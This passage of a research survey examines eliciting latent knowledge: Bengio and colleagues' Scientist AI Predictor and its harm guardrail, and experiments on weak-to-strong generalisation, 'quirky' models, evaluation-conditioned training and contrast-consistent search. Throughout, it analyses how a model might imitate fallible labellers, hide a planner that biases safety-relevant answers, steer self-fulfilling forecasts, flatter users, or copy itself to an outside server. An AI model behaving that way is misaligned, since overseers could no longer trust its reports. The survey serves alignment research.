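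Bengio and colleagues argue that this prior would disfavour theories with hidden goals, because the goals would take extra bits to describe. That doesn't work against Xu's version of the malign-prior argument, in which the goals arise from simple laws of physics and need no extra bits. Their other argument, that the inference machine has limited computing power, works better. A theory that made the machine work out somebody's long-term plans would leave less computing power for predicting the data, and simulating a whole universe would be far beyond the machine.

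*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the network, called the Predictor, in more detail. The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability Q(y | x). Before training, an automated process called contextualisation turns every source into records of two kinds. A factual record states a direct measurement, the output of a program or something proven. Almost everything else becomes a record that somebody said something, with the source and date. For example, a record could correctly state that the Flat Earth Society's website claimed in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upwards, even though the claim is false.

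Recording a sentence as something a person said also handles sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes a record that someone said hello, and "Red is the best color" becomes a record that someone expressed a preference. Bengio and colleagues use the same device to answer the objection that their system must take sides on whether moral claims can be true, since everyone can agree that a person said torture is wrong. But they offer no guarantee that the system would find the moral truth.

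The next step is to add the claim itself as a latent variable, one that the data don't show directly. A second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help explain a record. Whenever the record is "S asserted X", the proposals must include X, and the Predictor must give X a probability. Without this rule, the Predictor would get little training in judging whether claims are true, since most text outside mathematics and science consists of assertions.

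In the photograph with the hidden chair, the record is "the labeller wrote that the room has three chairs" and the latent statement is "the room has three chairs". Suppose the visible leg makes a fourth chair 90% likely. The labeller writes "three" 98% of the time if there are three chairs, and 90% of the time if a fourth is behind the curtain. Then

P(labeller writes "three") = 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.908

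P(three chairs, given that the labeller wrote "three") = 0.098 / 0.908 = 0.108.

The Predictor gives 91% when the user asks about the labeller and 11% when the user asks about the room, so the wording of the question determines whether it acts as a human simulator or a direct translator. The label raises the probability of three chairs only from 10% to 11%, because the labeller would probably have written "three" whether or not there were three chairs.

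### Penalising probabilities that don't fit together

The training loss, J, is zero only if all the Predictor's answers match the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues specify J by this property and don't give a formula. They describe training as removing inconsistencies between probabilities. A simple version would compare the two sides of the first equation above.

Suppose the Predictor gives "the room has three chairs" a probability of 95% before it receives the label. It also correctly predicts that the labeller writes "three" 98% of the time when there are three chairs and 90% of the time when there aren't. These probabilities imply that the labeller writes "three" 97.6% of the time overall, since 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.976. If the Predictor gives the correct overall figure, 90.8%, when queried for it directly, training can penalise the difference without using the true number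 of chairs.

However, the Predictor can remove the inconsistency in the wrong place. It could keep the 95% and instead change its model of the labeller, so that the labeller writes "three" 92% of the time when there are three chairs and 68% of the time when there is a fourth. These numbers also give 90.8%. Ruling them out requires other evidence, such as rooms where someone measured how often the labeller misses a hidden chair. The proposal therefore relies on coherence across the whole dataset, which is much harder to achieve by accident.

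The same requirement applies to the Explainer's arguments. A plausible argument that doesn't support its conclusion should produce conflicting probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues expect training to penalise it. To answer a question, a Predictor can also draw several sets of latent statements from the Explainer and average the answers they lead to.

### Whether facts repay the bits they take

All this depends on the Predictor treating "the room has three chairs" as a statement about the number of chairs in the room, rather than about what people generally believe about the room. To exclude the second reading, Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, the most probable theories will typically give facts about the world a central role, and that the trained Predictor won't confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning. They support both assumptions with informal arguments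 and call them empirical premises that anyone who builds the system should test.

The main argument is that one fact can explain many assertions. Suppose the data contain ten yes-or-no reports on each of 100 medical questions. If nothing connects the reports, describing them takes 1,000 bits. Now suppose each question has one hidden variable, and each report agrees with it 95% of the time. Describing the variables takes 100 bits, and describing which reports disagree with them takes about 286, for a total of about 386 bits.

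Christiano's two-stage prior relies on a similar hope, that a translator makes up for its length by helping to describe people. In the Scientist AI, a fact makes up for its length by helping to explain what people wrote. The Scientist AI version has the advantage of working with an ordinary simplicity prior. The number of bits it saves also grows with the number of assertions, whereas the two-stage saving can never exceed the length of the translator.

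But the example doesn't show that the hidden variables are facts. If medical opinion is wrong on six of the 100 questions, the variables that best compress the reports will match opinion and be wrong on the same six. The human simulator causes the same problem. A good world model will probably represent both the fact and the opinion, and the compression doesn't determine which one the Predictor uses the words for.

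Bengio and colleagues expect the surrounding evidence to determine what a statement means. The same words appear in the record "S asserted X" and in the statement X, so learning a single representation for both should be simplest. That representation also has to fit with paraphrases, translations, contradictions, measurements and the data about each source. A wrong meaning might fit some of this evidence but should fail to compress all of it.

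Much of this evidence would fit prevailing opinion equally well, because opinion is fairly consistent and survives paraphrase and translation. Direct measurements are better at separating truth from opinion. If a clinical trial contradicts what most doctors wrote, the theory needs one variable for the drug's effect and another for the doctors' belief. The assumption therefore looks strongest where measurements are plentiful and weakest where people share a mistaken belief about something nobody has measured. Honest answers would be most useful in those unmeasured cases.

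Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the assumptions by asking a model about the same claim, worded once as a fact and once as something a source said. They would also check that its answers stay the same when the claim is translated and that it doesn't accept contradictory claims. They also suggest asking factual questions on topics that the training data cover almost entirely through assertions. They report no experiments of their own. A stricter version of the last test would use questions on which common opinion is known to be wrong and leave the measurements that disprove it out of the training data.

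### A bound on dangerous predictors

Even if the exact posterior is honest, training only approximates it and might produce something harmful in the process. Bengio and colleagues therefore place the Predictor behind a guardrail. Designers specify a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. Before releasing an answer, the guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that H happens to the probability that it doesn't. If the increase reaches a set limit, the system withholds the answer.

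They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a threshold A_safe in total, judged by the exact posterior. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, a 1% risk could rise to about 1.1%. Their theorem states that at every step of training

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both factors are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and training could multiply the share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

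The share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell by definition, so the average over all bands can't be higher. The proof is short and easy to trust, but the argument still depends on the claim that both factors are small, and nobody can calculate either one directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but a failed search wouldn't confirm it.

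### Rare errors and simple rules

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given mistake and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They present this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

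An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. Suppose a Predictor's errors can point in a million directions, of which 10,000 matter for the harm. If errors are spread evenly, about 1% of the total squared error falls in the harmful directions on average. With these numbers, the appendix's formula implies that the share of Predictors with at least 2% in those directions is below about 10^(−849). Bengio and colleagues point out that the argument weakens if the loss barely changes in the harmful directions, because Predictors with the same loss would then vary most in those directions.

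Simplicity priors suggest a more basic problem with counting errors individually. A share of 10^(−20,000) corresponds to about 66,000 bits, but one short rule, such as "treat slow influence on a user as harmless", could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If the rule takes 100 bits, the probability that a network biased towards simple functions contains it might be nearer 2^(−100). That is still tiny, but it does not depend on the number of users or turns. Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher example showed that a simple pattern can take few bits to describe, however long it lasts.

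Some bad rules may even be simpler than the correct behaviour. A Predictor that estimates harm by predicting what human reviewers would say might be thousands of bits shorter than one that works out the harm itself. The first would have a higher loss than the second wherever reviewers are wrong. But the bound compares it with other Predictors at the same loss, and it could be unusually common among those. If the reviewers overlook the particular harm, R_shell might not be small.

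### Training without a stake in the outcome

The argument for a small C_bad is that training never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and developers can't choose between versions by watching what happens after release. This argument is meant to address the worry that a system trained for accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable. Observations made after release can enter a later dataset as ordinary records, but they don't affect the training run that produced the answers.

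The formal condition, consequence-invariance, uses rearrangements of the future that leave both the past and the prior unchanged. It requires training to treat a Predictor and its rearranged version alike. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the chance of moving up. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting a higher chance of "up" when the number is below 5 and a higher chance of "down" when it is above 5.

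An invariant Predictor can't steer the number towards 5 from every starting point. Up and down are mirror images in the prior, so any push towards 5 from one side of zero must come with an equal push towards −5 from the other, and there can be no push at zero. The Predictor could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. Even if the training process is invariant, the Predictor may not be invariant at every stage of training, because an untrained network makes asymmetric errors.

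A separate objection is that some forecasts make themselves true, so several different forecasts could each be correct. The proposal is to treat publishing a forecast as an action and predict its consequences. Ordinary code outside the Predictor then chooses among the possible forecasts by rules that people can inspect, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted risk. The same code can run searches or call other tools, which is the proposal's answer to critics who think a useful system must be able to act.

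This removes one important reason for a Predictor to mislead people. It doesn't address the tendency to imitate human answers, which comes from the labels and the prior. If training favours short functions and the shorter function outputs common opinion, C_bad could be large even though nobody rewarded any outcome.

The bound also measures danger relative to the exact posterior, which may be wrong. If the data contain too little about some hazard, a Predictor that copies the posterior perfectly can miss the hazard and still not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that the posterior behind the guardrail stays within the threshold over the whole period of use, since many small increases in risk could add up. The theorem does not cover misuse, hostile prompts or interactions between several Predictors.

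### Knowledge that never becomes a statement

Bengio and colleagues concede that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Users can ask the Predictor about any statement in its language, and its explanations have to contribute to its predictions. But its internal state could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses, and a hidden planner in the network could give coherent explanations while subtly biasing the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a planner would have to reveal itself in the explanations or make many coordinated errors, and they rely on the bound to make such errors unlikely.

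Imitative generalisation has the same limit, because the person using z benefits only from what z can convey. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out either method, since both use a prior as well as feedback on answers. But the hard case in *Eliciting latent knowledge* was a predictor whose concepts don't match human ones. In that case, requiring readable statements might leave out part of what the network has learned, or use familiar words for concepts that differ slightly from their usual meanings.

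Contextualisation is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues list what it has to achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm. The hardest decision is which records to treat as facts, because the posterior takes every record as certain. If a laboratory invents a result and the process files it as a measurement, no later evidence can reduce its probability, and the rest of the theory has to fit it. If the process instead filed it as "the laboratory reported this result", later evidence could still lower the probability that the result is true.

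By default, the proposal labels almost everything as a report, which is the cautious choice. However, direct measurements are the best evidence for separating facts from opinions. With fewer of them, the Predictor has less evidence for interpreting "the drug works" as a claim about the drug's effect rather than about what people say. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking data quality and giving more cautious answers when there is little evidence for what a statement means, but they don't say how many measurements would be enough.

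LawZero is developing the system. Bengio launched the organisation in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the system's core components. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one researchers were building. The eventual Predictor is supposed to be trained from scratch, so that it doesn't inherit habits from a model that imitates people. As an earlier test, Bengio and colleagues suggest retraining an existing language model on contextualised data and checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

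## What networks learn from human-labelled answers

The arguments about translators and simulators assume that trained networks behave as if they had a simplicity prior, and that predicting a labeller is simpler for them than reporting the truth. The bit counts in these arguments are mostly guesses, and they matter only if the first assumption holds. Researchers have tested that assumption fairly directly on small networks. The evidence on the second is less direct and more mixed.

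### Measuring the prior of a small network

To measure a network's prior, researchers can give it random weights many times and record which function it computes each time. A function's prior probability is the share of draws that produce it. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this prior for functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Each function is a list of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. The network had ten layers of 40 units, and they drew its weights from a Gaussian 100 million times.

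A function's complexity, K, was measured by how far a compression method could shrink its list of answers. A list of 128 yeses shrinks to almost nothing, so its K is low, while a random list hardly shrinks. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the prior roughly followed 2^(−K), like a simplicity prior.

The exact rate matters because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit. If the weight of each function halves with each extra bit, every level of complexity has about the same total weight. If the weight fell slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the total weight at each level would grow as 2^(0.2K), and the functions of 100 bits would together outweigh those of 20 bits by about 65,000 to one.

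Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions by spreading the initial weights more widely in networks that use the S-shaped activation function tanh. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training answers, and picking one at random does no better than chance on the other inputs. When the target function was simple, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 8 made significantly more mistakes than those with a standard deviation of 1. Their bias was still strong, with the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but it wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets. Because the architecture and training method stayed the same, the difference on simple targets is good evidence that the prior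 itself helps networks generalise.

The researchers also used the prior to predict which functions networks would learn. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a one in 850 chance of getting 64 random training examples right. Multiplying each function's chance of fitting the training examples by its prior gives a predicted posterior. The researchers compared this prediction with the functions that networks learned by gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points. It captured the main trends for three target functions, at different training-set sizes and with both spreads of initial weights. Gradient descent therefore behaved roughly like rejection sampling from random networks.

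However, 100 million draws can directly measure a function's probability only if it is above about 2^(−27). Christiano's example gave the simulator a 9,000-bit advantage, so the measured trend would have to be extrapolated more than 300 times further to apply to it. The measures of complexity also differ. A short program can produce a list of answers that no ordinary compression method can shrink, and nobody could write out a translator's answers to every possible question.

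### Larger networks and transformers

Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Spreading the initial weights more widely made random networks' functions more complex and trained networks less accurate. The researchers could not calculate the posterior for networks this large. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training process introduces.

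Fine-tuning a language model also doesn't start from random weights. The model has already learned many concepts, so the relevant measure is the number of *extra* bits it needs to answer as the translator or the simulator. Training on human text may have made that number very small for both.

Researchers can also choose a prior for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, instead of measuring the one it has. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) applies minimum description length, which adds the bits needed to encode the weights to those needed to encode the labels. It proves that, under some priors over the weights, a transformer's smallest possible total comes within a constant of the smallest total under any other prior and architecture as the transformer grows. In the proof, most of the weights act as an interpreter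 for a Turing machine, and a set of learned inputs holds the program.

The constant has the same effect as changing the programming language of the universal prior. If the constant is larger than 9,000 bits, the translator could be shorter under one near-optimal prior and the simulator under another. Shaw and colleagues add that the guarantee isn't enough to predict how well real, finite models will perform.

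They also built a version that gradient descent can use, with a mixture of Gaussians as the prior. On an algorithmic task, this version favoured a simple, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find such a solution. This is a problem for proposals that redesign the prior, because training might not find the translator even if the prior favoured it.

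### Testing whether honesty generalises

Christiano proposed a way to test the second assumption in a 2021 post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Trainers would take a model that can predict both English and French text but has seen few translations, and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They could check answers about grammar and definitions in reference books but couldn't judge a sentence's tone. The model would have information about tone because it uses tone to predict the next word. Bilingual speakers would then grade its answers about tone to find out whether training on grammar and definitions had made those answers accurate too.

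Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail. He was more hopeful about also training the model to give plausible answers about tone. If someone asks whether a writer is angry or sad and the model replies "*en colère* means 'angry'", they can reject that answer without knowing any French. Trainers could also ask about the same phrase in several contexts and penalise conflicting descriptions. A model could still pass by making up convincing answers. But since it has to be accurate about grammar and definitions, telling the truth about everything might be easier to learn. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

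He recommended using only three to five categories of question. Developers of advanced systems will face a similarly small number of jumps, such as from questions people can answer with careful thought to questions they never get right.

He also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from either outcome. He didn't expect models like GPT-3 to become human simulators, so a failure would probably have a more ordinary cause. A success might not generalize to knowledge that no human has, because honest answers about French sentences resemble text the model has already seen, while convincing false ones don't. He thought a more convincing test would be a model that learned to play a game such as StarCraft without ever having read about it, and then explained its positions.

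### Wrong answers for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on a related question in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, and he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital.

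The researchers then trained linear probes, which calculate a weighted sum of the activations in one layer and use it to separate true from false. They trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter, with Bob. In the training examples, the correct answer is also what the model outputs, so a probe could learn to detect either one, but the two differ when Bob is in the prompt.

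The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe trained on Bob's own answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the difference between them. It recovered 76% of the difference when the researchers fine-tuned the models by training only a small set of added weights, and 69% when they trained all the weights. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes tracked the model's false output.

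These models still represented the truth in a form a very simple reporter could read, even when they were about to output something false. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that truth is simpler than imitation, because Bob's mistakes were easy to read too. Probes trained on Bob's answers tended to keep following his rule when Alice was in the prompt. Probes trained on Alice's questions did not report what the model was about to say, but Alice's answers were always right, so the training did not involve a choice between reporting the truth and predicting what a fallible labeller would say.

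*Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on this work by training a second persona within the model instead of an external probe. A persona can reuse what the model has already learned, which could make both an honest reporter and a human simulator simpler.

### Large models with weaker teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how far a capable model copies a fallible labeller by using a small language model as the labeller. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Their measure was

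share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A perfect simulator of the teacher would recover none of it.

| Task | Share of gap recovered with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, and often over 50% for the largest students |
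| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, but sometimes over 40% when the teacher was only slightly weaker |
| Predicting which ChatGPT replies people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The students almost always did better than their teachers, but they agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. For example, suppose a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and a student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student matches every correct answer, the remaining 10% must be matches with wrong answers, which is a third of the teacher's mistakes.

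When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have increased the share recovered on the language questions by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. A pattern like this would follow from Christiano's argument about wrong labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, ordinary training should end in perfect imitation of the teacher.

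Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, which seems to count against the idea that imitation is easier for more capable models. But Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate people much more easily than these students imitated their teachers, because the students had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing and had never been trained to predict small language models.

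The researchers tested this concern with teachers that the students could easily imitate. The students were simple classifiers that used all of a model's internal features on a set of science questions, and the teachers used only some of those features. A student could therefore reproduce its teacher exactly, and it improved very little on the teacher's accuracy. When the labels contained the same number of random mistakes instead, students were much more accurate than their labels. When the researchers added random mistakes to the labels of an easily imitated teacher, students corrected the random mistakes but repeated the teacher's own. The accuracy of labels is therefore a poor guide to what a model will learn from them, unless one also knows how easily the model can predict the mistakes.

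Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they conflict with the labels, raised the typical share recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the largest student. This worked less well when teacher and student were close in size, and it could also reinforce mistakes the student was already confident in. Letting the student first read the ChatGPT conversations without the preference labels added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on the task of predicting those preferences. This suggests that the right answer is easier to learn when the model already represents the relevant concepts well.

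Burns and colleagues also tried penalising students whose answers changed with the wording of the question. This consistency requirement didn't improve results on the language questions they tested. A simulator that makes the same mistake for every wording would pass this requirement, which may be one reason it didn't help.

A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), found that the main limits come from the teacher's quality and the training objective, and warned against training for too long. For tasks with numerical outputs, it proved under certain assumptions that the student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly has no guaranteed improvement, since it never disagrees.

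### Imitating people's mistakes

The labellers in these experiments were other models or fixed rules. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) provides some evidence about people, because it trains a language model to simulate individual students, including their wrong answers. On questions from ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the weakest third of real students averaged 22% and the strongest third averaged 61%. A language model that was only instructed to play these students scored 83% for both groups. The trained simulator scored 15% for the weakest third and 68% for the strongest.

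Matching how often people make mistakes is easier than reproducing the specific mistakes they make. In two sets of dialogues, the trained simulator reproduced 31.5% and 56.5% of real errors, judged by three labels that describe an error's structure. These rates were 1.8 and 5.1 times those of the best alternative method. Imitating a particular person's mistakes therefore takes information that a short instruction doesn't supply, but training can provide a good deal of it. The experiment doesn't show whether this is more or less information than an honest reporter needs. A network might also learn to simulate professional labellers more easily, because they make fewer mistakes and their instructions make them more alike.

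Training on true answers also doesn't necessarily make a model more honest in general. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models trained to judge whether a text's author is male or female. Some were trained on true final answers and others on false ones, including answers that contradicted the preceding reasoning. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated questions, including some about topics the Chinese government censors. Training changed the models' answers to these questions, but the change was the same whether they had been trained on true or false answers. If the models had a general tendency to tell the truth, this training didn't strengthen or weaken it.

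Another way to test honesty is to compare a model's answers with each other. Anthropic uses scenarios from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model says what it believes, separately from whether its beliefs are true. Researchers ask the model a question in a neutral setting, then ask again under pressure, for example after giving it the role of a family's public-relations representative. A contradiction counts against the model, but a human simulator can pass by repeating the same mistake, as it can with the reworded questions.

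### Asking for a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (ECT; Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) lets a model learn what its evaluators want, but changes which evaluator it is asked to satisfy. Each training prompt includes a description of the evaluator. When people use the model, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in the training data. In the example of the room photographs, some training labels might come from "a person who glanced at one photograph" and others from "a person who studied two". A user could then ask for an answer that would satisfy "someone who has searched the room".

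Harris and colleagues expect a network's preference for simple functions to correct some errors in feedback, but not systematic ones. For example, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that earns a lot of reward if evaluators like agreement. If the prompt describes the evaluator, the model can learn that this particular kind of evaluator rewards agreement, and a different description should then remove the behaviour.

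In their first experiment, the researchers trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B on political articles that another AI model had written for four imaginary editors, two progressive and two conservative. The other model argued well only for the side the editor favoured. Each training prompt described the editor. The researchers then asked Llama for articles that an unbiased editor would approve of, and an AI judge compared its responses to pairs of requests from opposite political sides.

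The second experiment used the model Qwen2.5-7B and sums such as 4 + 5. A user proposes an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the model says whether it is correct. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which varied evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 in training:

| Model's verdict | Reward if the user is right | Reward if the user is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "You are correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
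| "You are incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

The training prompts set suggestibility to between 33% and 100%, and the test prompts set it to 0%. In both experiments, the researchers also trained models without descriptions and models with randomly shuffled descriptions.

| Training | Even-handed political answers | False positives on sums | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | 82.0% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
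| No descriptions | 49.8% | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled descriptions | 49.4% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| ECT | 64.8% | 21.6% | 73.8% |

A false positive means telling the user that a wrong sum is correct. ECT did better than both comparisons in each experiment. Shuffled descriptions didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the descriptions, not the extra text. In the political experiment, ECT undid a little under half of the damage from the biased articles. The model that wrote the articles and the judge were both Claude models, so Harris and colleagues treat the size of this effect with caution. The averages for sums combine very different runs. Six of nine ECT runs learned to follow the description closely, while the other three kept agreeing with users.

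The sums are a weaker test than they appear. When the user is wrong, agreeing earns 1 on average over all the evaluators, the same as disagreeing. Without descriptions, training therefore favoured neither answer, and the model's false positives stayed close to their starting level. With descriptions, telling the truth earned more whenever s was below 1, which was half the time. The model had therefore already been trained with evaluators who rewarded honesty, and the 0% prompt called for the same behaviour. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it with a suggestibility below the training range, which developers couldn't do for questions whose answers they don't know.

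The political experiment comes closer to the real problem because none of the four editors was unbiased. But two leaned one way and two the other, so an unbiased editor would fall between them. If every labeller misses the chair behind the curtain, they all err in the same direction, and the model has to extrapolate beyond the best labeller.

Harris and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that descriptions of evaluators will also contain errors. They reply that accurately describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second is that a model may use each description only to identify which real evaluators produced the labels. Such a model might treat "someone who has searched the room" as one more person looking at photographs, and answer "three". Harris and colleagues expect models to take such descriptions at least partly at face value, but say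 they are uncertain.

ECT also needs a translator. To predict what an evaluator who has searched the room would say, the model has to connect the fourth chair in its world model with the word "four", as a direct translator does. ECT can work with little further training if pretraining has already taught the model that connection. Neither experiment tests whether ECT would work for facts that no human writer has described.

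## Logical consistency as a training signal in language models

The experiments above trained models on labels that included mistakes. Consistency requirements need no labels, so researchers have used them to look for honest answers inside language models and to train models directly. There is good evidence that such a requirement can remove contradictions from a model's answers, but only weak evidence that it can favour a direct translator over a human simulator when neither contradicts itself. It could also extend good behaviour to inputs outside the training set, though its effect there depends heavily on how much those inputs differ from the training examples.

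### A statement and its negation

In an early attempt, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for true answers in a model's activations with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS):

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's activations for both texts.
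2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates the two groups.
3. Train a linear probe to turn each text's activations into a probability that the text is true.

The probe's training uses no labels. It minimises the average of this loss over all questions:

[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + [the smaller of p(Yes) and p(No)]².

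The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises probabilities close to 0.5. Suppose the question is whether a room has four chairs, and the probe gives "Yes" 0.8 and "No" 0.3. The first term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.3² = 0.09.

| p(Yes) | p(No) | First term | Second term | Loss |
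|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same perfect loss, so the loss can't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. They suggested that conjunctions could settle which end it is without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A alone.

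The tests covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and balancing its answers between the two options. It was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. The averages leave out one model that had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

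The most encouraging result came from prompts that began with several wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to recover something the model represented but didn't output. However, the model behaved much the same when the opening questions had correct answers, so the prompts may have lowered its accuracy just by being unusual.

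It is also unclear how much the consistency loss contributed. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that takes the difference between each pair of activations and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. This method doesn't use the rule about probabilities but still averaged 70.1%, so most of the benefit seems to come from pairing the texts.

### Alice's opinion passes the same test

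A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. A probe can instead track any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. It gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 if the question has the property, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question.

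For 1,000 questions there are 2,000 texts, two per question, and 2^2,000 ways to mark them true or false. Requiring opposite marks within each pair leaves 2^1,000 ways, one for every possible list of answers. Specifying any of these lists then takes 1,000 fewer bits, so the requirement doesn't change the odds between the true list and any other. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent all these lists. Which one the probe learns depends on the prior, which here means whichever pattern is most prominent in the activations.

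Farquhar and colleagues then changed which pattern was most prominent. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many CCS probes perfectly identified which word had been added.

In the next experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the last word of the text matched the word in Alice's sentence.

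That explanation doesn't fit a subtler version, in which the prompt stated no opinion about the text being classified. Alice sorted example texts by topic and always got companies wrong, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the same wrong answer as Alice for new texts about companies, while staying accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate here.

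This is another case of the human simulator, which can pass a consistency test by repeating the same mistake. Adding more rules of logic, such as one for conjunctions, would exclude simulators of people with inconsistent opinions, but not a simulator of a labeller who is consistently wrong about the chairs.

Burns replied to this kind of worry in a follow-up post, arguing that a model will contain only a few features that behave like truth, so people could list them all and pick out the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet.

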